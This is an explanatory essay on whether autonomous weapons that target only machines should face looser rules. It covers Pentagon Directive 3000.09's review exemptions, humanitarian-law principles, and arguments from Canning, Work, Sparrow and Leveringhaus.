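# Should AI systems that only target other machines face looser rules?

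## What does it mean for a system to target only machines?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. States have discussed rules for such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, which make decisions by consensus. Some armed forces and AI companies have written their own rules. Many of these rules and proposals require less human control or review of a system if its targets are objects, such as missiles, drones or computers, rather than people. A rule of this kind is a machine-target exception.

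The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun mounted on warships. When more missiles come in than the crew can handle, an operator switches the gun to automatic, and it tracks and shoots down the missiles by itself. The US Navy has had it in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. A small drone that searches a street for a human figure, selects one and dives at it follows much the same sequence of sensing, matching and attacking, but its target is a person rather than a missile. An autonomous weapon is anti-personnel if its makers design it, or its users employ it, to target people directly.

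It is uncertain whether anyone has used an autonomous weapon in battle. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by the legal forum Just Security. When the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, renewed a joint appeal for rules on "killer robots" in August 2026, they had still not confirmed any use on the battlefield, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Yet the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already in use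 against missiles, radars and warships. The most likely explanation is that the two statements use different definitions, a common problem in this debate.

### Who decides, and when

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered reviewed in 2026. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Its broad category is the autonomous weapon system, defined above. An operator-supervised system is one whose operator can watch and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. In the popular terms given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous system,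 "on the loop" of a supervised one, and otherwise "out of the loop".

A target group must be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks that an operator selects. "Any tank of this model" is a class, and a weapon that searches for members of a class is autonomous. Some cases are harder to classify. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is no longer clear that a human selected the targets.

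An engagement has four steps. The system's sensors detect something, such as a radar echo or a burst of network traffic. The system identifies it, usually by comparing it with a stored profile. It then selects that object as a target, rather than choosing another or holding fire. Finally, it engages the target, for example by shooting at it or jamming it.

The Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that attacks radars, goes through all four steps alone. Before launch, its operators choose a search area, load a library of the signals that hostile air-defense radars emit, and set how closely a signal must match. The Harpy then circles over the area and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in the library. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the attack ends. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, uses this example to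 argue that selection is never wholly automatic, because people choose the category of target before the machine finds an individual member of it.

A human can decide at several points. Before activation, commanders settle what the system may attack, where, for how long and at what level of certainty. Between selection and engagement, an operator can approve or refuse each target. During the engagement, a supervisor can still call it off if there is time to notice the mistake. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in every case. The Congressional Research Service notes that a commander's decision about when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough, even without manual control. The drafts in the UN talks refer to human judgment and control, meaning the human involvement needed to keep a weapon's use and effects within the law.

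The same hardware can run in more than one mode. The Altius, a drone made by the US arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. A weapon's category can therefore depend on a setting or a standing order, both of which are easier to change than a design.

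Governments also disagree about what the words mean. Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in the UN talks, from a sensor detecting something to a legal judgment that it is a lawful target. In 2018 Britain suggested that the Phalanx detects targets within limits set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. On that view the Phalanx is not an autonomous weapon, although it is one under the US definition when it runs in automatic mode.

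### Drones, missiles and intruders

Most of the cases for machine-target exceptions involve three types of system. One is counter-drone systems, which find small drones and then jam, capture or destroy them. Demand for these systems is rising quickly. After a surge of unauthorized drone flights over US bases, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Small drones have nobody aboard, but they often fly in the same airspace as aircraft carrying people.

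Missile defense is the oldest family of these systems. The Phalanx protects one ship, and the German MANTIS system similarly defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Both provide local defense, which means protecting a defined area or a valuable asset for a defined period. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Most of these weapons follow fixed rules and don't use the machine learning behind today's AI.

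Autonomous cyber defense is software that detects an intrusion and acts against it without waiting for a person. A mild version locks an account or disconnects an infected computer from the defender's network. A more aggressive version could strike back at the server the attack seems to come from, which may belong to a bystander the intruder has also hacked. Whether such software is a weapon depends on its effects. Sari notes that Australia's official definition includes intangible devices and the "neutralisation" of objects, which would cover some of this software. Software that only isolates a computer on its owner's network is hard to describe as a weapon.

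### Four kinds of machine target

"Machine" covers targets whose destruction has very different consequences for people. The easiest case is an uncrewed munition in flight, such as a missile closing on a ship. Nobody is aboard, no civilian depends on it, and destroying it probably saves lives. The system could still mistake another object on the radar for a missile, and debris or stray shells could hit people. "Only machines" therefore describes the designers' intended target and doesn't guarantee what the system will hit.

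An uncrewed vehicle is a more complicated target. The Pentagon reportedly has a project, called Whiplash, to build autonomous armed jet skis, which would be obvious targets for an enemy and would carry no crew. But uncrewed vehicles also survey farmland and deliver medicine, and they move among people. A system that attacks them has to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, a problem that hardly arises when the target is an anti-ship missile.

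The label can mislead when the machine has a crew. Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area, checks one camera image after another until it finds a Russian tank, and destroys it. The software recognizes a vehicle, but the explosion also kills the soldiers inside. In US usage the tank is still a materiel target, a term for equipment such as munitions, drones, vehicles, ships and aircraft, with or without people in it. Even a warship with hundreds of people aboard counts as one. An earlier version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, allowed supervised local defense "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". That wording also did not rule out targeting crewed machines, since a system can select a vehicle without representing the people in it.

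Some machines have no crew, but people elsewhere depend on them. A hospital may keep its records on a server, and an ambulance service may send its calls through a communications satellite. An attack on either can do serious harm even if no one is near it. How far the law protects such systems is partly unsettled. The ICRC has called for more discussion of how the law protects civilian computer systems and data in war, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

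The label "machines only" is most informative when the target is a munition in flight. When the target is a tank or a server, the label describes what the sensor or software looks for but indicates very little about who gets hurt.

### Looser in what sense?

People who favor or oppose "looser rules" for machine targets may have quite different things in mind. At least four are in play:

- A system can fall outside a legal definition, and then none of the duties attached to that definition apply. The US directive, for instance, leaves out cyberspace capabilities. The June 2026 draft from the UN talks leaves out weapons for which the people behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.
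- A system can skip senior review, the high-level Pentagon approval that the directive requires for some autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. Certain supervised defenses against materiel targets do not need it. They still go through testing and an ordinary legal review.
- A system may need no human approval for each engagement. This is the Phalanx in automatic mode.
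- An AI company's terms of use may allow the system. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, fell out over (among other things) the use of Claude in "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase that Horowitz complains nobody can pin down. Terms like these bind a customer by contract and do not make anything lawful or unlawful in war.

A system can face loose rules of one kind and strict rules of another. A semi-autonomous missile skips senior review because a human picks every target. An autonomous munition that hunts tanks could pass senior review and then attack without approval for each strike. A company can also refuse to supply a system that every government rule permits.

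An argument for relaxing one rule may not support relaxing another. If a ship has only seconds to stop a missile, that is a good reason not to require an officer to approve each burst of fire, but it doesn't justify skipping a review that takes place long before the ship sails.

### The rules of war protect people from attacks on objects

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, still applies under all of these exceptions, whatever the weapon or target. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and in customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

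The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Some objects meet this test because of their present use or location, such as an apartment block that an army has turned into a headquarters. Others, such as missiles and tanks, are military in themselves and are called military objectives by nature. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons and limits all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Such a treaty would stop autonomous weapons from attacking apartment blocks and most servers, but it would still let them attack a crewed tank.

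Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian harm includes damage to property as well as deaths and injuries. Horowitz gives the example of a radar-homing missile whose target is on the roof of a school or hospital. Even if the radar is a lawful target, the attack can still be illegal because of the harm to the building and the people inside. Soldiers in a tank do not count in this calculation because they are lawful targets, but they are protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. ICRC (2026) raises the danger to wounded and surrendering fighters as an objection to anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The same concern applies to attacks on crewed machines, because software that recognizes the shape of a tank may not detect that its crew is surrendering.

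The third rule, precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that keep civilian harm low. Sari stresses that verification applies to the individual object. Mobile rocket launchers as a class are military by nature, but a person or system still has to establish that a particular vehicle is a launcher and not a lorry. International judges reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general at the siege of Sarajevo. They refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and looked at the status of those targeted in each incident.

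How hard it is to identify a military target depends on the weapon. The Harpy detects hostile radar signals, and emitting such a signal is what makes its target military. A munition that uses a camera to recognize launchers relies on learned visual features that launchers tend to have but other vehicles may share.

There is an ongoing legal dispute about when operators must verify a target. On Sari's reading, the ICRC expects them to do so before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari thinks this is impossible when the weapon itself finds the target, because until then there is no particular object to verify. Proportionality also can't be fully judged until someone knows where the object is and what surrounds it. The disagreement matters little in practice for a gun firing at missiles over open sea, since the operator knows roughly what will come and that few civilians are around. It matters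 a good deal for a munition that will spend an hour looking for launchers among villages. The ICRC says in its position paper that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly where civilians are absent, and warns that limits on where the weapons are used and what they target are loosening.

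## Why would anyone want looser rules for machine targets?

In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed that armed robots should attack weapons by themselves and leave attacks on people to human operators. His paper, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, gave largely practical reasons. Supporters of exceptions for machine targets also argue that missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, that destroying a missile is morally different from killing a person, and that missiles are easy to recognize. These arguments support different rules, and some have little to do with whether the target is a machine.

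### One operator for every robot

The Dahlgren engineers expected the law to be a major obstacle. Canning (2009) recalls in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that in September 2003 they invited lawyers from the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense to a meeting about robots that could "decide for themselves when to pull the trigger". According to Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, the Navy's lawyers were going to insist on a human operator for any armed robot designed to target people, but thought a robot that targeted only weapons might be allowed to fire by itself.

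Requiring an operator effectively tied one person to each armed robot, which Canning called a "performance- and cost-killer" for any force that wanted large numbers of them. People are typically the largest cost over a military system's lifetime, so a hundred robots with a hundred operators would save very little money.

Canning proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". The robot would find, identify and destroy enemy weapons without human approval. If commanders wanted to attack a person, an operator would take over by remote control, and a "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch the robot between the two modes. Canning and Dabringer explain the idea with an archer, saying the robot may aim at the bow or the arrow but not at the archer. The 2006 slides cite as precedents five systems that US forces had already deployed, including the Phalanx gun and the Patriot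 air-defense missile. Two of the others, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile and a seabed mine called CAPTOR, were designed to sink crewed vessels. Canning wrote that people might still die "as a secondary consequence of going after the weapon of war".

Canning and Dabringer would have the robot treat the people using a weapon differently depending on whether they carry it or ride in it. If a soldier is carrying a rifle, the robot could first drive the soldier away from it with a non-lethal device such as Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully. Canning's "dream machine" would walk up to an enemy soldier, take the rifle, saw it in half, hand back the pieces and say "Have a nice day!" If a crew is riding in a tank or a warship, the robot could disable the engine or steering, or put a hole through the tank's gun barrel, without destroying the whole vehicle. Canning and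 Dabringer accept that a limited number of the crew, who are lawful targets, may still die.

This plan doesn't fully match the slogan, because to drive a soldier away from a rifle, the robot has to find the soldier and aim something at them. That is using force on a person without human approval, even if the force isn't meant to kill. In his summary, Canning also gives the enemy the choice to abandon the weapon and live or keep using it and die. A robot that enforced this choice by itself would come close to being an anti-personnel autonomous weapon. His slide on protecting the robots goes further and lists killing the source of incoming fire as an active defense, on the grounds that the shooter has by then shown hostile intent. He doesn't say whether an operator would have to approve the shot.

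The plan offers even less to civilians who are near the weapon or own one. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that men in many conflict zones carry weapons as a matter of honor. A robot that reliably detects rifles would therefore find many people who aren't fighters.

Canning also used landmines to argue for not targeting the people who use weapons. He pointed out that most of the world has given up anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines cause much less controversy. But on the same slide, he attributed the harm mainly to how long anti-personnel mines stay lethal. A mine that switched itself off after a week would still target people, but it would avoid most of that harm.

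The laws of war also did not require Canning's distinction between people and things. His slides quote an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who held that in many situations there is no legal difference between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. Canning chose to narrow the list of targets because lawyers doubted that a robot could tell an insurgent from a civilian. Saving on operators is a reason to want autonomy against any target. Restricting the targets to weapons makes autonomy safer only if the robot recognizes weapons well and detects who is standing around them.

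### Ten missiles, one operator

The argument from time is stronger. Suppose a ship detects ten missiles at once, 20 km away, and must engage each one before it comes within 5 km. At 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missiles cover those 15 km in 50 seconds. At 850 meters per second, they take about 18. If an operator needs 8 seconds to examine and approve each engagement, he or she can approve six in the slower attack and two in the faster one. The remaining four missiles in the slower attack, or eight in the faster one, pass the 5 km mark before anyone has approved a shot at them.

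The figures are only illustrative, but the usual solutions, more operators and earlier detection, don't help much. Against the faster missiles, the ship would need five operators, each approving two engagements without interfering with the others. Ten approvals take 80 seconds, during which a fast missile travels 68 km, so the radar would need to detect it 73 km away. A missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is much closer than that.

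Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces the US military's interest in automating air defense to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the automatic modes of the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm their operators. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, writes that the Phalanx can reportedly track up to six targets at once.

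One compromise would be for the system to handle clear cases by itself and refer doubtful ones to a person. Sparrow objects that this assumes the machine can identify which cases are doubtful, which may take as much judgment as resolving them. The objection is strong when the system has to determine whether a man with a rifle is a fighter. It seems weaker for a radar track, where the system can measure whether an object is too slow to be a missile. Still, doubtful cases have to reach a person who has time to decide them.

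A better reply to the time argument is that the operator doesn't have to approve each missile separately. They can look at ten tracks coming from the enemy's direction and authorize fire on the whole group. This takes 8 seconds in total, leaving 42 seconds against the slow missiles or about 10 against the fast ones. When an attack is likely, the commander can also authorize automatic fire before the missiles appear.

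Work generalizes this idea, arguing that once a person has deliberately decided on a lawful attack, the weapon may complete the remaining steps by itself, within limits of space and time that people have authorized. Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb dispenser that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which looks for an armored vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Approving each attack separately would take 40 operators. Work thinks that requiring separate approval might push commanders back to unguided bombs, which would do more damage to whatever is nearby.

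Group authorization keeps much human control. A person decides that an attack is under way, which group to fire at, in what area and for how long. Under Work's principles, that person must also know enough about the weapon, the target and any civilians in the area to judge whether the attack is lawful. But the operator mostly loses the chance to refuse individual engagements. If the seventh track is a patrol plane returning to the ship, somebody must notice within the 10 seconds left for all ten engagements. In practice, the remaining safeguard is to stop the whole system. Work notes that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, and that this matters especially when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

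Control also weakens as the search area and time grow. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested a small munition called LOCAAS, which could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers. Officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. The ship's operator has at least seen the group of missiles on a screen, while the person who launched a LOCAAS would have been authorizing attacks on whatever it found that resembled a launcher.

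*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, relies even more heavily on decisions made in advance. It argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. Deveraux calls stopping an incoming missile a "generally accepted battlefield necessity" and an example of people and machines working as a team. The argument fits a ship's gun quite well, but as a general test of human control it is too easy to pass, since somebody launches every weapon. Deveraux also requires trained planners and operators, restrictions specific to each mission, and investigations when something goes wrong, which could make the test harder to pass.

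If authorizing a group counts as human judgment, the time argument no longer requires an exception for machine targets. A ship's defenses could satisfy an ordinary rule that people must exercise judgment over the use of force, as long as the rule doesn't require a separate approval for every shot. The argument also applies to machines with people in them. Work's 40 munitions were searching for armored vehicles, which normally have crews.

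### Is destroying a missile morally different?

When the Phalanx shoots down a missile, it protects the sailors on the ship without selecting anyone to kill. Even critics of autonomous weapons tend to accept this use. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes the widespread view that a machine making life-or-death decisions is an affront to its victims' dignity. It adds that "purely anti-materiel and defensive" systems, such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, "are not considered problematic".

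Their phrase combines two properties, defensive and anti-materiel, that don't always go together. A Harpy that attacks an unattended radar is anti-materiel, but it doesn't protect anyone the way a ship's gun does. A gun that guards a base by shooting intruders is defensive, but it targets people. The moral argument is strongest for a system with both properties, and a rule that mentions only the type of target ignores whether the system is defensive.

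Two philosophers treat machine targets separately, though neither fully sides with supporters of looser rules. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) starts from UN Secretary-General António Guterres's statement that machines with the power to take lives are "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus observes that if this covers only weapons programmed to attack people, it might still allow others, such as one that hunts enemy tanks. Leveringhaus expects armed forces to prefer "more easily identifiable targets" like tanks, missiles and submarines anyway, since software can't tell a fighter from a civilian.

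But Leveringhaus does not conclude that these weapons are acceptable. Any weapon can kill as an intended effect or as a side effect, and Leveringhaus considers the side effects the more serious moral problem with autonomous weapons. An autonomous submarine, for example, might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. Leveringhaus calls deploying autonomous weapons, including those aimed only at objects, "with few exceptions, morally reckless". One possible exception is deploying them in extremely remote places.

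Sparrow is at first more sympathetic to the idea, arguing that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, "at least in specific restricted domains, is stronger than critics have acknowledged". These domains include fighting submarines, aircraft, tanks and artillery, where software may be able to tell military from civilian objects reliably. Yet Sparrow ends up supporting a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, on the grounds that even in war we have to relate to our enemies as people, a view that follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If a machine picks the victim, that relation may be missing, however accurate the machine is.

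Sparrow acknowledges that if the robot is merely a tool, the relation could hold between the victim and the officer who launched it, as it might with a cruise missile. He then falls back on what sending a robot to kill expresses. Because public hostility to the idea is widespread, he thinks it expresses disrespect and treats people "like vermin". A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), rejects the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons as "illusory". Leveringhaus makes a similar point about dignity, noting that a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't choose who dies either.

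Whoever is right about this, the objection from respect doesn't apply to a missile, which has no one inside to disrespect, but it does apply to most of Sparrow's restricted domains. Submarines, aircraft and tanks are on the list because software can recognize them, and they usually have people inside. A rule based on respect would therefore separate crewed from uncrewed machines, whereas one based on ease of recognition would group tanks with missiles.

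Leveringhaus has another argument that supports the same conclusion and is easier to defend. A soldier may decide not to kill out of pity or mercy, even when killing would be permissible, while an autonomous weapon carries out its program. Leveringhaus counts this as a real loss, though one that saving many lives could outweigh. Nothing is lost when the target is a missile, because nobody would want to show it mercy, but someone might want to spare a tank crew that is trying to surrender. Canning replies that the robot could disable the tank without killing the crew. This would help if the weapon were that precise, but it doesn't help with a torpedo attack on a submarine.

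Critics also ask who is responsible if an autonomous defense destroys the wrong thing. Some see a "responsibility gap" because nobody can fairly be blamed for behavior that was unforeseeable. Leveringhaus answers that people who deploy such a weapon knowingly impose the risk that it will do something unforeseen. States can also pay compensation, as the United States did after a soldier left a base in Afghanistan without permission and killed civilians. Work wants every unintended engagement against noncombatants investigated, and Canning wanted robots to record their sensor data, partly to show whether an enemy had tricked them. These answers address blame reasonably well, but they make mistaken engagements less likely only insofar as people learn from earlier ones.

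Perhaps the best reason to tolerate some risk from a defensive weapon is that it saves lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who supports autonomous weapons, has argued that machines only need to do better than human soldiers at sparing civilians. Sparrow replies that a soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't be excused on the grounds that others typically kill three. Arkin's comparison seems fairer for missile defense, where without automatic fire there is often no shot at all and the missile hits the ship. But the risk and the benefit fall on different people. The gun protects the crew, while its errors may kill passengers in a passing aircraft.

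Some also worry that weapons that spare one's own soldiers make it easier to use force. Sparrow's *Predators or plowshares* (2009) warns that robotic weapons may make going to war politically easier. Leveringhaus responds that it is hard to know which wars would have happened without these weapons.

### When are machine targets predictable?

According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the core objection to autonomous weapons is that they can't reliably distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Supporters of machine-target exceptions can answer that a missile is much easier to identify as a lawful target than a person is. An anti-ship missile moves fast toward the ship it is attacking, and very little else behaves like that. Over open sea there may also be few civilians to hit by mistake.

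Sparrow and Leveringhaus both use predictability to separate autonomous weapons from automatic ones, though the US definition does not. Sparrow calls a weapon autonomous only if it remains somewhat uncertain what it will attack even when it works perfectly, so he excludes the Phalanx as "automatic". For Leveringhaus, autonomous systems are by definition less predictable than automated ones. Neither philosopher's criticism of autonomous weapons is therefore aimed at a simple gun that shoots at missiles. This helps supporters of a narrow exception, but not anyone who wants to extend the same leniency to a learning system that hunts vehicles.

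The CAPTOR mine may be the best example of a predictable weapon. It sat in deep water and listened for submarines. Work rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Most of this safety came from the surroundings and from planning, so the same mine would have been far more dangerous in waters that civilian submersibles used.

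Predictability depends first on what else is nearby, because a signature is only distinctive compared with the objects around it. Tanks look different from cars and trucks to a camera, a radar or a heat sensor, and Sparrow thinks warships differ from merchant ships too, but less clearly. Canning's slides show a cruise ship beside a warship, with a question about how to tell them apart. Small drones can be even harder to distinguish, since soldiers, farmers and hobbyists may fly the same model.

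The signature also has to indicate that the object is a lawful target now. Sparrow mentions retired tanks that children climb on in playgrounds, and foreign warships passing through an enemy's waters. A warship so badly damaged that it is no longer a threat may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fight. Missiles avoid this problem almost entirely, because a missile on course for a ship is in use as a weapon and has no crew who could surrender or be wounded.

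There must be few civilians in the area for as long as the weapon is active. Sparrow suggests keeping autonomous weapons inside a carefully drawn "kill box", preferably in the air, in space or under water. On land this might mean warning civilians to leave before the fighting starts, though some can't leave and others come back. Sparrow admits that this is more controversial.

Finally, someone has to be able to notice when these conditions stop holding. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report from the Dutch peace organization PAX, explains why older defensive systems were relatively easy to control. The operator was in the same place as the weapon, could see the situation change and could switch the weapon off. The target profiles were also simple, essentially projectiles in the sky, so the operator could understand what might trigger it. PAX is worried about newer systems that move around,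 cooperate in swarms and use AI to recognize more complicated targets. These systems can fail the conditions even if they target only machines. An empty drone above a crowded market is harder to attack without endangering bystanders than a crewed submarine in deep water, although the submarine attack may kill a hundred people.

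## How do US military rules and AI companies' terms treat machine targets?

The Pentagon doesn't automatically exempt a weapon from senior review because it targets only machines. Under Directive 3000.09, the exemption depends on the type of target combined with other conditions, mainly what the weapon is defending, what kind of force it uses and whether an operator is watching. A munition that flies out to search for tanks, for example, still needs senior review. Members of Congress and AI companies have set different limits, and most of these rules were under dispute in 2026.

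### Which weapons skip senior review

To pass senior review before formal development, a weapon needs approval from two under secretaries of defense (one for policy, one for research and engineering) and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. The Department of Defense's 2023 version of the directive exempts four groups of weapons from both rounds:

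- Semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets for local defense, to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations or platforms with people in them.
- Operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

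Semi-autonomous systems are exempt even if they attack people, because an operator picks each target or group of targets. The other exemptions are for systems that target machines, but each also depends on other conditions.

The Phalanx gun on a crewed destroyer fits the local-defense exemption even in automatic mode, since it shoots at missiles, protects the crew and has an operator who can stop it. A jammer that finds drones and cuts their radio links is exempt even if no one supervises it. The tank-hunting munition needs senior review because it uses lethal force and isn't protecting anything. A sentry gun that picks out intruders by itself also needs senior review, because people are not materiel targets.

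The local-defense exemption covers only defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks." Vincent reports that some of the drone flights over US bases have raised fears of foreign surveillance, but a drone taking photographs is not obviously attacking anyone. On a strict reading, a supervised gun designed to shoot down spy drones over a base would need senior review, while a jammer designed for the same job would not.

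### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 version, which the Department of Defense amended only administratively in 2017, had a shorter list of exemptions. It exempted semi-autonomous systems, supervised local defense of "manned" installations and platforms, and non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on materiel targets. For local defense, it defined permitted targets as anything but humans, whereas the 2023 version uses the term "materiel targets".

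The 2023 version also allows "networked" defense. Under the old wording, a weapon defending a crewed ship had to be on board that ship. Now it can be elsewhere and receive its data over a network, and a weapon defending a base need not be at the base. A sensor or launcher a few kilometers away may see or reach a missile sooner. But the older systems were easy to control partly because the operator, the weapon and the ship or base under attack were all in one place, and networked defense removes that advantage.

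The bigger change is the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and there is a fair case for it. A supervised gun that may shoot down missiles without senior review when defending a crewed ship is no more dangerous to bystanders when it defends an uncrewed ship from the same missiles. The US military also plans to use many more uncrewed vessels, and an undefended one is an easy target.

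However, the moral argument for automatic missile defense relied heavily on the sailors it saves, and uncrewed platforms carry none. The exemption for them is also worded more loosely than the one for crewed platforms. It doesn't mention local defense or require a time-critical or saturation attack. The directive's flow chart for program officials repeats the difference, so it is probably deliberate. Since materiel targets include crewed machines, a supervised gun on a drone boat could apparently be designed to fire on a crewed patrol boat that came too close, killing people to protect equipment, without senior Pentagon officials reviewing the design first. An operator would still have to be able to stop the gun, and the law of armed conflict would still apply.

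The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to select their own targets if they lost contact with the operator. The 2023 version drops this sentence and exempts only semi-autonomous systems without any autonomous mode. The effect is probably much the same, since a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and so would not be exempt.

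Observers have disagreed about how restrictive the directive is. The 2012 version let senior officials approve weapons outside the exempt groups through the ordinary review, without a waiver. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) therefore seems to overstate the restriction when it describes that version as a ban on lethal force by fully autonomous weapons, though a temporary one that officials could waive. The 2023 revision was the first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision made the procedure clearer without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

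### Cyber weapons are outside the directive

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed platforms. A ship's gun that is exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's rules on testing and training, but software that attacks a server does not have to, at least under this policy. Those rules also don't cover the CAPTOR mine, which targeted crewed submarines.

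In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz explained that the directive had excluded cyber systems since 2012 and that other policies govern them. The department "did not believe that adding a cyber requirement" was necessary. This is reasonable if the other policies are good, but the exclusion applies regardless of what the software attacks. The directive covers neither a program that disconnects an infected laptop nor one that shuts down a foreign power station.

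### What exempt weapons still have to pass

Physical weapons that qualify for the exemption must still allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Engineers must test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Operators must be trained, and their controls must show what the system is doing and how to turn it off. Lawyers must review each weapon before the military acquires or modifies it, and the service that owns it must watch for changes that call for new tests.

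Senior review largely consists of checking these same things, so an exemption mainly removes scrutiny by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. Those officials can also refuse approval, which ends the project or at least sends it back. Before development starts, they must verify that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", a check with no exact counterpart in the general rules. This may be the most important check for a counter-drone gun near an airport.

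The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", and states that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive sets no number for "acceptable". Three senior officials have to be satisfied that a reviewed weapon is safe enough, whereas exempt weapons are left to people in the ordinary acquisition process, who may be under more pressure to deliver.

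Two safeguards limit how broadly a program can apply its exemption. Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to make officials document why a weapon qualifies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders also may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without senior approval. For example, a captain would need that approval to reset a ship's automatic gun to choose people as targets.

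In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review that some weapons normally need. The 2012 version did not allow this waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that limit, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews, so the practical effect may be small.

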